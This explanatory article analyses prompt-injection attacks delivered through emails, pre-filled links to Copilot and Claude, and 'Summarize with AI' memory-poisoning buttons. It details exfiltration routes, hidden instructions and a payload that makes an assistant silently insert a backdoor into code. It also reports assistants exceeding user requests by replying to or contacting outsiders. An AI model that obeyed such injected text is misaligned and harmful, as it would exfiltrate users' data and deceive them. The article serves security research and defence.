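An attack described in the same OpenAI post, which worked 50% of the time, shows how a user's request can help a payload succeed. The malicious email looked like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. Among ordinary tasks, it asked the reader to find an employee's name and address in the inbox. It then said the reader's assistant had full authorization to submit these details to a compliance system, at an address the email supplied.

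In the test, the user asked ChatGPT to do deep research on the day's emails and to "read and check every source which could supply information" about their new employee process. The email fit this request because it offered a place to get information about employees. Given the instruction to check every source, visiting the address in the email could seem like thorough research. A request for a list of the day's senders would have given the assistant no reason to go there.

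OpenAI published no rate for a narrower request, so the 50% figure alone doesn't show how much the wording contributed. The company's Safe Url check now covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, so ChatGPT can block such a leak or ask the user to confirm it.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared two kinds of user request. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version falsely claimed that the user's assistant already had permission to reply, and the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. They gave each email to Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, with a request either just to summarize or to review the user's mail and reply where needed.

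With the broad request, the model replied to more than 97% of the emails, as it should have. With the request for a summary, it still replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of those without it. Limiting the request lowered the reply rate by more than 40 percentage points, while the attacker's clause raised it by about four. This model often exceeded its instructions even without the false claim.

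A version of the model specially trained to resist prompt injection did worse, replying to 88.2% of the emails containing the false claim when the user had asked only for a summary. Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, Meta's filters for detecting injections, performed at about chance level in telling the two versions of an email apart. The filters receive only the email, but whether a reply is appropriate depends on what the user asked for.

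Users of newer models gain more from stating a limit explicitly. Another of the paper's experiments involved no attacker. A colleague's email thread contained one task the assistant was allowed to do and one that nobody had approved, which was writing to an outside contact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider 6% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the user added that external messages needed their approval, the rate fell to zero for Claude and GPT-5.4, and to 12% for GPT-5.2.

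Someone who pastes an article could similarly ask for a summary and tell the assistant to ignore any instructions in the text. The experiments on email suggest that this would help, and it takes one sentence. But it depends on the user suspecting that the text might contain instructions, and it doesn't help people who paste a prompt because they want the assistant to obey it.

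## Copilot links that send a prompt when clicked

A link can put a payload into the user's own message without the user copying or pasting anything. In 2026 one security company published three attacks of this kind on Microsoft's Copilot assistants. In each, the link led to a real Microsoft site, and the victim only had to click it.

### How a web address carries a prompt

A web address can include parameters, which are named values, listed after a question mark, that the site reads as the page loads. Search engines use them so that a link can open the results for particular words. Many AI products similarly use a parameter called "q" to carry a pre-filled prompt. Varonis, the company that found all three flaws, gives a harmless example in *Reprompt* (2026) of a link to Copilot with "Hello" as the value of q. Copilot responded as if the user had typed the word and pressed Enter.

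Products offer these links because they save typing and make automation easier. A website can have a button that opens an assistant with a question already filled in, and people can share a useful prompt as a link. But anyone can write such a link, and the assistant gives the prompt in it the same authority as pasted text, even though the user never typed or pasted it.

Few people would read the prompt, even though it is visible in the link's address. A link in an email can show any words the sender likes, and the address behind it replaces spaces and some punctuation with codes, so a long prompt looks like the long strings of characters in many ordinary links.

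The usual advice about suspicious links doesn't help much either. Checking the domain (the part of the address that identifies whose site it is) and watching for misspellings and fake sign-in pages works against attackers who need to bring the victim to a site they control. Here the attacker wants the victim to reach Microsoft's real site, because the victim is already signed in there, so no password is requested, and the assistant can already see their data.

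Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, warned in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) that phishing filters may also have difficulty detecting a malicious link on a Microsoft domain. A company could block every Copilot link that contains a prompt, but that would block legitimate ones too.

### Reprompt

The first attack, Reprompt, affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. The attacker could send the link by email or any other channel. When the victim clicked it, the browser opened Copilot in the victim's signed-in session, and Copilot processed the prompt immediately, without the victim having to submit or approve anything.

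Copilot had some protection against leaks. It usually refused to open a web address without a good reason, and it could remove sensitive data from an address before opening it. The researchers got past the refusals by making the visit look like part of a task the user wanted help with. The safeguard that removed sensitive data applied only to the first request.

After the prompt in the link ran, Copilot fetched further instructions from the researchers' server, which could base each new question on the previous answer. In their demonstration, the researchers asked for the user's name, local time and location, then for what Copilot had learned about the user and a summary of their last conversation. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) confirms that they obtained the target's name, location and details from the chat history. Varonis also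 suggests that an attacker could ask which files the user had opened that day or what vacations they had planned, but it reports no results for these questions.

Because the later instructions came from the server, neither a careful reading of the link nor software inspecting the first prompt on the victim's computer would have revealed what the attacker meant to take. The attack kept running even if the victim closed the Copilot tab a second after clicking, whereas Schwartzman's slower attack on ChatGPT had left the user some time to interrupt it.

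Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in August 2025, and a patch was in place as of January 13, 2026, according to dates that Windows Central (2026) attributes to Varonis. A Microsoft spokesperson said in SecurityWeek's *New ‘Reprompt’ Attack Silently Siphons Microsoft Copilot Data* that the company had rolled out protections for this scenario and was adding others against similar techniques. Reprompt didn't affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version businesses use with their own email and documents.

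### SearchLeak

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published five months later on June 15, describes a one-click attack on the business version of Copilot. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, which finds things in a company's emails, meetings and files. Its links also had a q parameter, which Microsoft intended for search queries, but Copilot followed whatever was in it as instructions. The researchers knew the technique from Reprompt and were surprised that it worked in a product supposed to have stronger guardrails.

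Through SearchLeak, an attacker could reach much more data. Enterprise Search can access whatever the employee can in their mailbox, their calendar, and the company's files on Microsoft's SharePoint and OneDrive storage services, without the employee connecting any extra apps. It can do less than a general chatbot, but search is nearly all an attacker needs to find confidential material.

The data also left by a different route, which combined two older kinds of web flaw. As in Samoilenko's attack on ChatGPT, the assistant's answer contained an image whose address carried the stolen text. Microsoft's software was meant to make such images harmless, but it did so only after the answer was complete, when the browser had already requested the image. The page also allowed images only from approved sites, but Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was one of them, and the researchers could get Bing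 to forward the request to their own server.

In the demonstration, Copilot sent out the subject line of an email this way. Some services put one-time sign-in codes in the subject line, and an attacker with such a code may be able to get into another account. The victim might have seen Copilot "thinking" for a moment and then a strange answer. Varonis also lists salary data and acquisition plans among the things at risk, since some employees can open them, but the demonstration didn't extract either.

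Microsoft had published its own notice, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on June 4. It rates the flaw as critical and states that Microsoft has fully mitigated it and that customers don't need to do anything. It also scores the flaw 6.5 out of 10 on the standard scale for software flaws and classes the attack as requiring user interaction. The US National Vulnerability Database scored the flaw 7.5 because it assumed that no interaction was necessary, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*.

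Microsoft's classification is more accurate, since the attack requires a click. But the scale has only two settings for interaction, "none" and "required". A flaw that needs one click gets the same setting as one that needs the victim to click, look at a strange prompt and press Enter, so the score can't show how much protection users get from having to send the prompt themselves.

### CoSnitch

The third attack again targeted Copilot Personal. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the company reported the flaw to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches about eight months later, on August 18, 2026. Microsoft therefore already knew about this second one-click flaw in the product when the public learned that it had fixed the first.

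The researchers found the flaw by questioning Copilot. They asked how a link could run a prompt without any action by the user, and Copilot answered that it couldn't. They kept asking why not, framing each question as a natural follow-up. While explaining why, Copilot mentioned an undocumented parameter and described the protections that had supposedly disabled it. The researchers built a link with that parameter, and the prompt ran as soon as the page loaded.

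By this account, a link with only the q parameter filled the message box, but the user still had to press Enter. Adding the second parameter made the prompt run without that step. In the account of Reprompt, however, q alone was enough to run the prompt. Varonis doesn't explain the difference. Microsoft may have changed how the links worked after the August 2025 report, but this is a guess.

CoSnitch could also reach data outside Copilot. Users of Copilot Personal can connect services such as Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar, and a prompt from a link could use those connections just as the user could. In one test, Copilot looked up the sender of the latest email in a connected Gmail account and passed the address to an outside server. In another, it retrieved the body of a message that contained a password. Neither test relied on a flaw in Gmail, because the user had given Copilot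 permission to read the mail and the link let a stranger use that permission.

A separate attack on Copilot's memory requires the user to ask for a summary rather than click a link that runs a prompt. The researchers published a web page with hidden instructions and asked Copilot to summarize it. Copilot produced a normal summary but also saved the attacker's instruction for use in later conversations. In one example, the planted text led Copilot to treat a known software vulnerability as harmless. The instruction stayed until the user found it in the memory settings and deleted it. Changing the password did not remove it.

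Microsoft says it has fully mitigated CoSnitch and that users don't need to do anything. It scored the flaw at 8.8, well above SearchLeak, because it judged that an attacker could tamper with data and disrupt the service as well as read information. Its notice credits three people, one at Varonis, one at Microsoft and one with no listed employer. The separate credits suggest that they found the flaw independently, in which case it probably wasn't very hard to find.

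Microsoft hasn't disclosed how it fixed the problem, as TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* points out. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company disabled the hidden parameter, limited what a prompt from a link can do, or both.

### What a Send button would have changed

For an attack by link, the chance that the user supplies the payload has two parts:

P(supply) = P(click) × P(send | click)

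In all three cases, clicking the link also sent the prompt. If Copilot had always waited for the user to press Send, some victims would not have sent it. Nobody knows how many, because the researchers tested the software without studying how people react to it.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 people who receive a link click it, and that 4 of those 10 would go on to press Send. Requiring them to press Send then prevents 6 of the 10 thefts, but an attacker can make up for this by sending 250 links instead of 100. The requirement helps more against an attacker who is after one particular person, because a target who becomes suspicious may not fall for a second link.

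With Reprompt, a pause before the prompt ran would have shown the victim an odd request containing an unfamiliar web address. Closing the tab at that point would have worked as a defense, since nothing would have run yet. But the visible text still wouldn't have revealed what the attacker planned to ask for next, and pressing the button once would have set off the whole series of requests. An attacker could also use the lure to explain the odd text in advance, for example by presenting it as a puzzle for Copilot to solve.

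A Send button would be more of a nuisance in SearchLeak's case, because people who open a link to search results expect to see results. Microsoft could avoid the extra step by treating the text in such links only as search terms, so that no model reads it as instructions. The attack also needed all three of its weaknesses, so fixing either of the two older web flaws would have stopped the version the researchers demonstrated, even if links still ran prompts as soon as they were opened.

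CoSnitch is the clearest case, because Copilot already had a confirmation step and the attacker could switch it off from inside the link. A Send button that no link could override would have blocked the automatic theft from Gmail until the victim pressed it. It would not have stopped the planted memory, because the users typed and sent that request themselves. To prevent that, Copilot would have needed to ask before saving anything new.

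In advice that followed these disclosures, Varonis recommends reading pre-filled prompts before running them, and United Nations University advises the same "whenever possible". Users couldn't do that with these links, because the prompt ran as the page loaded. The advice suits products such as Claude, whose links fill in a prompt that runs only when the user presses Enter.

Other precautions don't depend on the user pausing. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* recommends removing unnecessary connected apps and periodically checking Copilot's memory for suspicious entries. Having fewer connected apps would have reduced the damage from CoSnitch, but it wouldn't have helped against Reprompt, which used none, or SearchLeak, where the product is meant to have access to company data.

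The better protections for those two were on Microsoft's side. Varonis advises companies to treat text from a link as untrusted and to keep safeguards in force through every follow-up request. Both measures would protect people who click and press Send without reading. They also matter for attacks that don't involve a link. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes ReLeak, a set of three now-patched flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that attackers could exploit with only an unread email in the victim's inbox.

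### Whether criminals used these links

No criminal is known to have used any of the three attacks, and the thefts described above were all demonstrations by researchers. Microsoft lists SearchLeak and CoSnitch as not exploited, and Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone abused CoSnitch. The support is weaker for Reprompt. It comes from a security vendor's summary, PointGuard AI's *Copilot “Reprompt” Attack Enables Session Hijack and Data Exfiltration (with VIDEO)*, which mentions no evidence of real attacks.

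How reassuring this is depends on who could have noticed an attack. A victim would have seen very little, and a company's security software would have recorded only Copilot fetching a web page, which it does routinely. The absence of customer complaints is therefore weak evidence. Microsoft's statements are better evidence because it runs the service and receives the prompts, but it hasn't described how thoroughly it searched for past abuse.

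Businesses, on the other hand, have already used pre-filled prompts on the public, with “Summarize with AI” buttons that write to an assistant's memory.

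## Claude links that fill in a prompt and wait for Enter

Links to Anthropic's assistant Claude can also carry a pre-filled prompt, but on the web Claude doesn't act on it until the user presses Enter. In March 2026, the security company Oasis Security published an attack that worked despite requiring this step. *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026) explains how the company combined three flaws, together named Claudy Day, to steal past conversations from an ordinary Claude account.

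### From a search ad to a filled message box

The attack began when someone searched Google for Claude and clicked an ad that displayed Anthropic's real web address. Google requires the address in an ad to match the site the ad links to. The attacker's link passed this check because Anthropic's site had an open redirect, a page that forwards visitors to any address written into the link. The redirect immediately sent the visitor to a new Claude chat with the attacker's prompt in the message box.

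The attack doesn't look like a scam because the victim chose to visit Claude, the address in the ad was genuine, and they arrived at the real product. Google lets advertisers choose their audience by location, profession or income, or upload a list of email addresses, so an attacker could aim the ad at particular people.

The message box showed a harmless request, but the link also sent Claude instructions inside formatting code that the box didn't display. In one of Luz's examples, the user sees only a request to summarize the news, while Claude is also told to write ten jokes about horses. An attentive person would notice the extra text when the full message appeared in the chat, but this happened only after the user pressed Enter, when Claude was already acting on it.

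Luz assumes the visitor presses Enter, but people who open Claude usually have their own question, and some would delete a request they hadn't written. The visible text therefore also has to persuade the visitor to submit it, and Oasis didn't measure how often it would.

### A way out through Anthropic's own service

Claude can search a user's earlier chats, which may include details of the user's health, finances and work even if the account has no connected apps. In the demonstration, the hidden text contained instructions for Claude to find an earlier message about health and save it to a file.

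Getting the file out was harder because Claude runs code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can connect only to a short list of approved sites. Claude also has a tool for opening web pages, but it wasn't available for the first message in a chat, and Claude tended to refuse suspicious addresses anyway.

One of the approved sites was Anthropic's API, the service through which other programs use Claude. An attacker can open a free account there and put the account's access key in the hidden text. Oasis first considered having Claude send the stolen text to the API as a prompt, but Anthropic doesn't show account holders the prompts sent with their keys. Instead, Claude used the attacker's key to upload a file containing the stolen text through the Files API, which saved it to the attacker's storage.

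The hidden text presented all this as a coding exercise. Luz reports that the wording worked consistently but gives no success rate. Claude didn't ask the user to approve the search of old chats or the upload, so pressing Enter was the only confirmation step.

Claudy Day used a new way to get malicious instructions into Claude, but Rehberger had reported the same method of getting data out five months earlier. His *Claude Pirate*, on Embrace The Red, shows Claude uploading a past conversation after the user asks it to analyze a malicious document. Anthropic closed his October 25, 2025, report within an hour as out of scope, but five days later it confirmed that such flaws were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. PromptArmor, another security company, then used the method to take files from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant for office work.

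### What the user approved

By pressing Enter, the user approved the text they could see in the box. Claude also received the attacker's instructions and treated the whole message as the user's. Reading carefully would not have helped, because the user could not see those instructions before sending the message.

Pressing Enter counts as approving a message only if the text displayed beforehand let the user find everything the model would receive. Designers of electronic signatures have a similar rule, "what you see is what you sign", because a signature means little if the software can swap the document.

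A company can meet this condition by stripping out everything the box can't display, which shrinks *M*, or by showing the formatting code as plain characters, which enlarges *D*. Luz recommends the first option, which is better for most users because they would have trouble judging a box full of code.

The condition is necessary but doesn't make a prompt safe. It would not have exposed the later instructions in the Reprompt attack on Copilot, or helped a user understand what an optimized gibberish prompt does.

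### The desktop link that skipped Enter

In July 2026 Oasis published a second attack, this time on Claude Desktop, the Claude app for macOS and Windows. The new attack worked without the user pressing Enter, which Oasis Security's *PromptFiction* points out was still necessary in Claudy Day.

Claude Desktop registers its own type of link with the operating system, much as Zoom does, so that clicking one opens the app. These links could carry a prompt, which the app sent as soon as it opened, before the victim could read it. The attacker could put the link in a web page, a document or a chat message, or behind the same kind of search ad as before.

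The prompt appeared in the chat afterward, but Claude Desktop folds long messages, showing only the opening lines and a "show more" button. Oasis put a long, harmless request for a picture made of text characters at the top and the payload underneath. A victim who glanced at the chat would have seen a strange but innocent request and Claude's answer to it. With Claudy Day, by contrast, sending the message made the hidden text visible.

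On a standard installation, the attacker could again steal past conversations through the Files API. The damage could be much worse if the user had installed the Filesystem Server, a popular Anthropic extension that lets Claude read and write files on the computer. Depending on the settings, though, Claude asks for permission before each write, and an unexpected request might have made the user suspicious.

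Oasis avoided this by instructing Claude to do nothing at first, but to add a few lines to any program it wrote later in the session and not to mention them. These lines would connect to the attacker's computer when the program ran. In the demonstration, the user later asked for a short script to check a news feed. Claude asked for permission to write the file, as the user expected, and the user agreed. The script contained the extra lines at the top, with a placeholder for the attacker's address.

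The user confirmed only that Claude could write a file they had asked for. They could have found the added lines by reading the script before running it, but people who ask an assistant to write code don't always check it first, and some can't read code.

In *PromptFiction*, a shorter post for general readers, Luz (2026) blames the app for passing on a prompt with no proof that a person had written it or agreed to send it. Luz doesn't blame the model, which followed the prompt as designed. This is a fair description of the link but less convincing as a full defense of Claude, which also agreed to upload private messages with a stranger's key and to keep quiet about code that opened a connection to an outside computer.

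### What Anthropic has fixed

Anthropic fixed the hidden text in web links before Oasis published Claudy Day. It also changed Claude Desktop in version 1.1.2321 so that a link only fills in the prompt and the user has to send it. That version was probably out well before the July report. On February 25, Anthropic told users affected by an unrelated fault to install version 1.1.4328 or later (*Claude Desktop failing to open for some users*, 2026). If Anthropic numbers its releases in order, version 1.1.2321 was out before then, and anyone who kept the app up to date had months of protection before the details became public.

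Another researcher had independently found and reported the desktop flaw before Oasis did. That researcher didn't intend to publish, so Oasis published its findings with Anthropic's permission.

The open redirect took longer to address. In March, Oasis said work on it was still under way, and by July Anthropic had blocked this way of delivering the link.

The status of the Files API is less clear. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes a fix for Claude Cowork. A filter now blocks any request from Cowork's isolated environment to Anthropic's API unless it carries the token issued for that session, so an attacker's key no longer works. Rehberger had suggested much the same fix in October, proposing that the sandbox communicate only with the signed-in user's account.

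Anthropic's post doesn't say whether ordinary Claude chats got the same protection. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026), last updated on May 27, still lists everything except the hidden text as being addressed. The July report credits Anthropic with closing the redirect but mentions no change to the Files API. The Files API matters more than the redirect because an attacker could use it to send data out after any successful injection, including one in a pasted prompt or an uploaded document.

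### What Enter is worth when the prompt is long

With these fixes in place, the user of a Claude link can in principle see the whole prompt before sending it. Anthropic's *Open Claude Desktop with a link* describes the text as filled in "so you can review and send it". The prompt can be roughly 14,000 characters long, which is about 2,300 words at six characters per word, counting spaces, or some ten minutes of reading. An attacker can put a harmless request at the top and the payload far below it, where the user will find it only by scrolling.

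For Enter to stop an attack because of what the prompt contains, three things have to happen:

P(stop) = P(shown) × P(read | shown) × P(refuse | shown, read)

In Claudy Day the first factor was zero. The formula didn't apply on Claude Desktop, because the app sent the prompt without waiting for Enter. For a long visible prompt the first factor is one, so the result depends on the user. If 30% of users read as far as the payload and half of those notice something wrong, requiring Enter stops 15% of the attacks. These numbers are invented, since no study has measured how many people read a long pre-filled prompt. Evidence from similar situations suggests that both percentages are low.

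Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, asked 15 people to review README files, the instructions that come with software projects. The files contained visible malicious instructions meant for AI agents, and none of the 15 flagged them. In a group this small, that would happen about one time in twenty even if 18% of people would normally notice the instructions. The participants were also checking the files for clarity, not safety. In that respect they resembled users who have no reason to suspect a prompt, but the study can't show how well people do after a warning.

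A larger study, *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), had 39 people carry out tasks on copies of real websites, such as those of airlines and car rental companies. Before they could finish, a privacy policy popped up containing malicious commands and false justifications for collecting irrelevant personal data. All but one of them (97.4%) consented. People often skip privacy policies, and most have learned that they must accept them to continue, so they would probably be less willing to send an unfamiliar prompt. But the study does show that an approval button under a long text can be nearly useless as a check on its contents.

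Reading the prompt may not be enough either. Anthropic's post on containment describes an internal security exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. The email looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, and the employee ran the prompt. It was fully visible and read like routine setup work, but one step told Claude to read the file holding the employee's cloud passwords and send its contents to an outside address.

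This was one person, and the post doesn't mention whether they read the prompt first. It does report that Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt (96%), a rare measurement of how often a model follows a payload from an innocent user. The same post gives a success rate of about 0.1% for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the 96% comes from one prompt that had already worked. Anthropic's explanation of the failure, which applies to any pre-filled prompt, is that its defenses in the model check for departures from what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user.

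To get users to read prompts filled in by links, Claude Code now shows the warning "Prompt from an external link" until the user sends or clears the text, according to Anthropic's documentation. If the prompt is longer than 1,000 characters, the warning also includes the prompt's length and an instruction to scroll through all of it, because long prompts can push instructions off the screen. Claude Desktop's help page mentions no such warning, although users do have to confirm any folder that a link tries to open.

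The warning is sensible, particularly its statement that somebody else may have written the text, but we don't know whether people scroll after reading it. A stricter option would be to limit prompts from links to what fits on the screen. That would inconvenience people who share long prompts for good reasons, but they could still send the prompts as text to paste.

Luz instead proposes requiring approval before Claude uses any tool in response to the first prompt of a chat. In Claudy Day, this would have given the user a second chance to stop, just before Claude searched their old conversations. It would have done less against the desktop attack on files, where the harmful step came later and the user expected the request. Anthropic concluded from its own exercise that only limits on Claude's environment would have worked: a network block on the upload and a barrier between Claude and the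 password file.

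## “Summarize with AI” buttons that write to an assistant's memory

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were using pre-filled links to plant advertising in assistants' memory. The links were behind buttons labeled "Summarize with AI" or behind ordinary share links.

Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found about 50 different prompts of this kind (their post gives both "50" and "over 50"). The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses promoting themselves, and one was a security vendor. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, mistakenly gives the number of prompts, over 50, as the number of companies.

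The count includes only buttons whose links appeared in the email that Microsoft reviewed. Microsoft didn't publish how many links it reviewed, how many people received the ones it counted, or how many clicked them. The study shows that the practice had spread to many industries, but not how common it was in any of them.

### A summary and a second request

The button opens an assistant with a prompt to summarize the page and remember the site as a trusted source, often for a particular subject such as cryptocurrency or event planning. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to remember, including product features.

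If the assistant stores the second request, the request can affect later conversations that have nothing to do with the page. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks the button on a blog post and weeks later asks the assistant to research cloud providers. The assistant strongly recommends the company that the button promoted, and the finance chief, who has forgotten the click, signs a contract worth millions.

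The lure works because the user gets the summary they wanted. Any harm comes later, when the assistant answers a different question with what looks like an ordinary recommendation. Unlike most people whose money is stolen, a user steered toward a slightly worse invoicing tool may never find out.

Most of these prompts are only a sentence or two long, so if the assistant waits for the user to press Enter, as Claude does, the user could read the whole prompt in a few seconds. That gives them a much better chance of noticing the injected instruction than they had with the long prompts in Claude links. But the prompt begins with the summary request they meant to make, and the added request to remember the source sounds routine and harmless.

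Most of the sites looked professional, which also makes the lure more convincing. Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a site may trust its comments and forums too, where anyone can write, but Microsoft didn't test this.

### The ready-made tools

In *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, the marketer Yesilyurt (2025) proposed the buttons, with instructions, as an answer to falling traffic from Google. The post calls the method CiteMET, for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable", and describes the goal as "SEO for AI memory". SEO, or search engine optimization, means getting websites to rank higher in search results.

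Yesilyurt supplied sample links for five AI services, a free link generator and a WordPress plugin. Yesilyurt also suggested that online shops run a campaign of these links before Black Friday, so that assistants would already have the brand in memory when shoppers started asking what to buy.

Microsoft traced the prompts it found to tools of this kind, including a free code package named after CiteMET. In an earlier version of its post, Microsoft also named Yesilyurt's link generator. These tools let a company add the buttons about as easily as it installs any other plugin. Microsoft's report came less than eight months after Yesilyurt's post.

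### How many attempts worked

Microsoft counted attempts but didn't measure how many of the prompts an assistant stored, or whether any of them changed the advice someone received. It notes that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. It does show one success with a fictional website built for the purpose, which appears among the assistant's memories as a trusted source after a click on the button. The serious harms in the post, such as a small business that puts its reserves into cryptocurrency and fails, are hypothetical.

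Yesilyurt's evidence is screenshots of visits from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. They may show that people reached the site through these assistants, but people can follow a link in a summary they have just requested even if the assistant has stored nothing in memory.

The best later measurement used documents instead of buttons. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, added payloads to news articles, legal filings and other texts, and gave them to models that could save memories. For a planted memory to do anything, the assistant has to store it, retrieve it in a later conversation, and let it influence the answer:

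P(effect) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(used | retrieved)

The researchers compared two payloads, a made-up user review at the end of the document and a template that an AI attacker had refined over many rounds using a second model's explanations of why earlier versions had failed. The table gives results for false memories about preferences, beliefs and similar matters. The last column covers later conversations on a related topic, with the memory already retrieved.

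| Model | Stored: fake review | Stored: refined template | Influenced the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 64.2% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 95.0% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% | 85% |

The system retrieved the planted memory at least 90% of the time when the later conversation was on a related topic, but only 3% to 8% of the time when it was unrelated. Even when retrieved, the memory influenced at most 6% of unrelated conversations. A memory praising a cryptocurrency site should matter when the user asks about investments, but rarely when they ask about dinner. This limits the damage but still suits an advertiser who wants to influence questions about investments.

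GPT-5.5 retrieved 92% of the planted memories in related conversations, so the refined template's overall chance of having an effect on that model is about 0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54, or 50%. If the later stages had the same success rates for the fake review, its overall chance would be about 2%.

It is hard to know which figure better fits marketing buttons. The marketers' prompts are plain, like the review, and as far as we know nobody has refined them against a model's defenses. But the review was part of a document, while a button puts its request in the user's own message, and users are entitled to ask an assistant to remember things. Commercial goals were also among the easiest to plant. The figure for buttons could be well above 2%, and it probably differs a lot between products.

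The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks by hand on the live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22. These rates are high partly because the attacks had already worked in the main experiment.

### What the assistants do before saving

According to Microsoft, Copilot asks the user before saving something it noticed on its own. But if the user tells it to remember something, it saves the information and then shows the notice "Memory updated". A button's prompt uses the word "remember" and arrives as the user's message, so Copilot would save the information without asking unless one of Microsoft's filters caught the prompt.

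ChatGPT saves what users ask it to remember and can also save other details it finds useful. In June 2026 OpenAI expanded a background process, called dreaming, that builds up memory from many conversations without anyone asking for it. A promotional prompt might now affect ChatGPT's memory even if it never mentions remembering. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes several ways to view memories afterward but doesn't mention a notice when one is saved. *How to Manage ChatGPT Memory* (2026), a guide from the software vendor AI Toolbox, says ChatGPT "rarely confirms" that it has saved something.

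Claude saves things to memory during a chat both on its own and when the user asks, according to Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reports that since August it has left out sensitive subjects, such as the user's health or religion, unless the user turns them on. That setting protects privacy, but it wouldn't obviously keep an advertisement for sales software out of memory.

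The model often has little guidance on what to save. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives the example of OpenClaw, an AI agent whose standing instructions use vague criteria like "relevant or important information". A claim that a clinic's website is an authority on back pain could easily meet such criteria.

### Attack or aggressive marketing

Yesilyurt sees the buttons as the next stage of SEO. In this view, every website that search engines index already feeds AI models, and the buttons only let its owner influence how. In *CiteMET Method Part 2*, Yesilyurt (2025) also defends the related practice of adding notes to articles that tell AI systems when to cite them, writing "This isn't spam." After Microsoft's report, the engineer behind CiteMET said that "remember" was never intended to be coercive (de Wet, 2026, *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild could swing enterprise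 cloud*).

This defense has some merit because the request is in plain English, the assistant can ignore it, and the user can delete the result. Many of Yesilyurt's own templates don't mention memory. They ask ChatGPT to compare a product with its alternatives or adapt a recipe to a diet, and a button that does only this is a convenience.

Microsoft calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning" and compares it to adware, software that keeps showing people ads they never agreed to. Some marketers are uneasy too. Stan Ventures, an SEO agency, describes it as "ethically gray territory", and *Microsoft*, an article in the marketing trade publication Search Engine Journal, calls the hidden text "prompt injections".

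With SEO, a search engine can tell when a website is praising itself and weigh that praise against what other sites publish. A memory request from a "Summarize with AI" button instead appears to come from the user, so the assistant may save it as the user's own preference, and competitors have no chance to respond.

Writing to an assistant's memory this way is therefore prompt injection whenever the user doesn't want the memory, whatever the company's motives. The button's label is deceptive because it mentions only the summary. If it read "Summarize this page and remember us as a trusted source," it would be an advertisement that people could accept or decline. Probably very few would click it, which is a good reason to think the shorter label misleads them.

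This attack is less serious than stealing someone's email, and most victims would lose little. But several of the prompts promoted health and financial sites, and a biased answer on those subjects can be harmful. A criminal could also use the same kind of button to promote a fraudulent investment.

### Keeping a planted memory out, or finding it later

No single patch can end the practice, because the links and the memory feature both work as designed. Microsoft says it has added protections to Copilot and could no longer reproduce the reported behavior in several cases, which it doesn't list.

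Pulipaka and colleagues tested defenses that tell the model not to form memories from outside documents. The best-worded instructions cut the refined template's success rate on GPT-5.5 from 99.8% to 1.2%. When the attacker could adapt to the defense, the rate was 15.2% on GPT-5.5 and 64.6% on Kimi K2.6. These instructions may do little against buttons, because the hardened models still saved things when a user directly asked them to, as they should, and a button's prompt looks like a direct request from the user.

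The product can detect that a prompt came from a link, which is information the model lacks. It could hold back any memory from such a prompt until the user answers a question like "Remember this site as a trusted source for finance?" People can answer that without reading the prompt or understanding prompt injection. Users who share links to set up each other's assistants would have to click once more.

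A notice after saving is weaker because it appears while the user is reading the summary. But the user at least learns that something happened, and soon enough to connect it to the button.

Without a notice, users have to remember to check their saved memories, which Microsoft recommends doing from time to time. Even then, a planted memory may look like a preference they once expressed, and ChatGPT's memory summary may omit it. Deleting the chat doesn't remove the memory in ChatGPT or Microsoft 365 Copilot, since both store saved memories separately. ChatGPT can also show the sources of personal information it used for an answer, such as a saved memory. This could help users notice a planted memory when it affects an answer, but the list may be incomplete.

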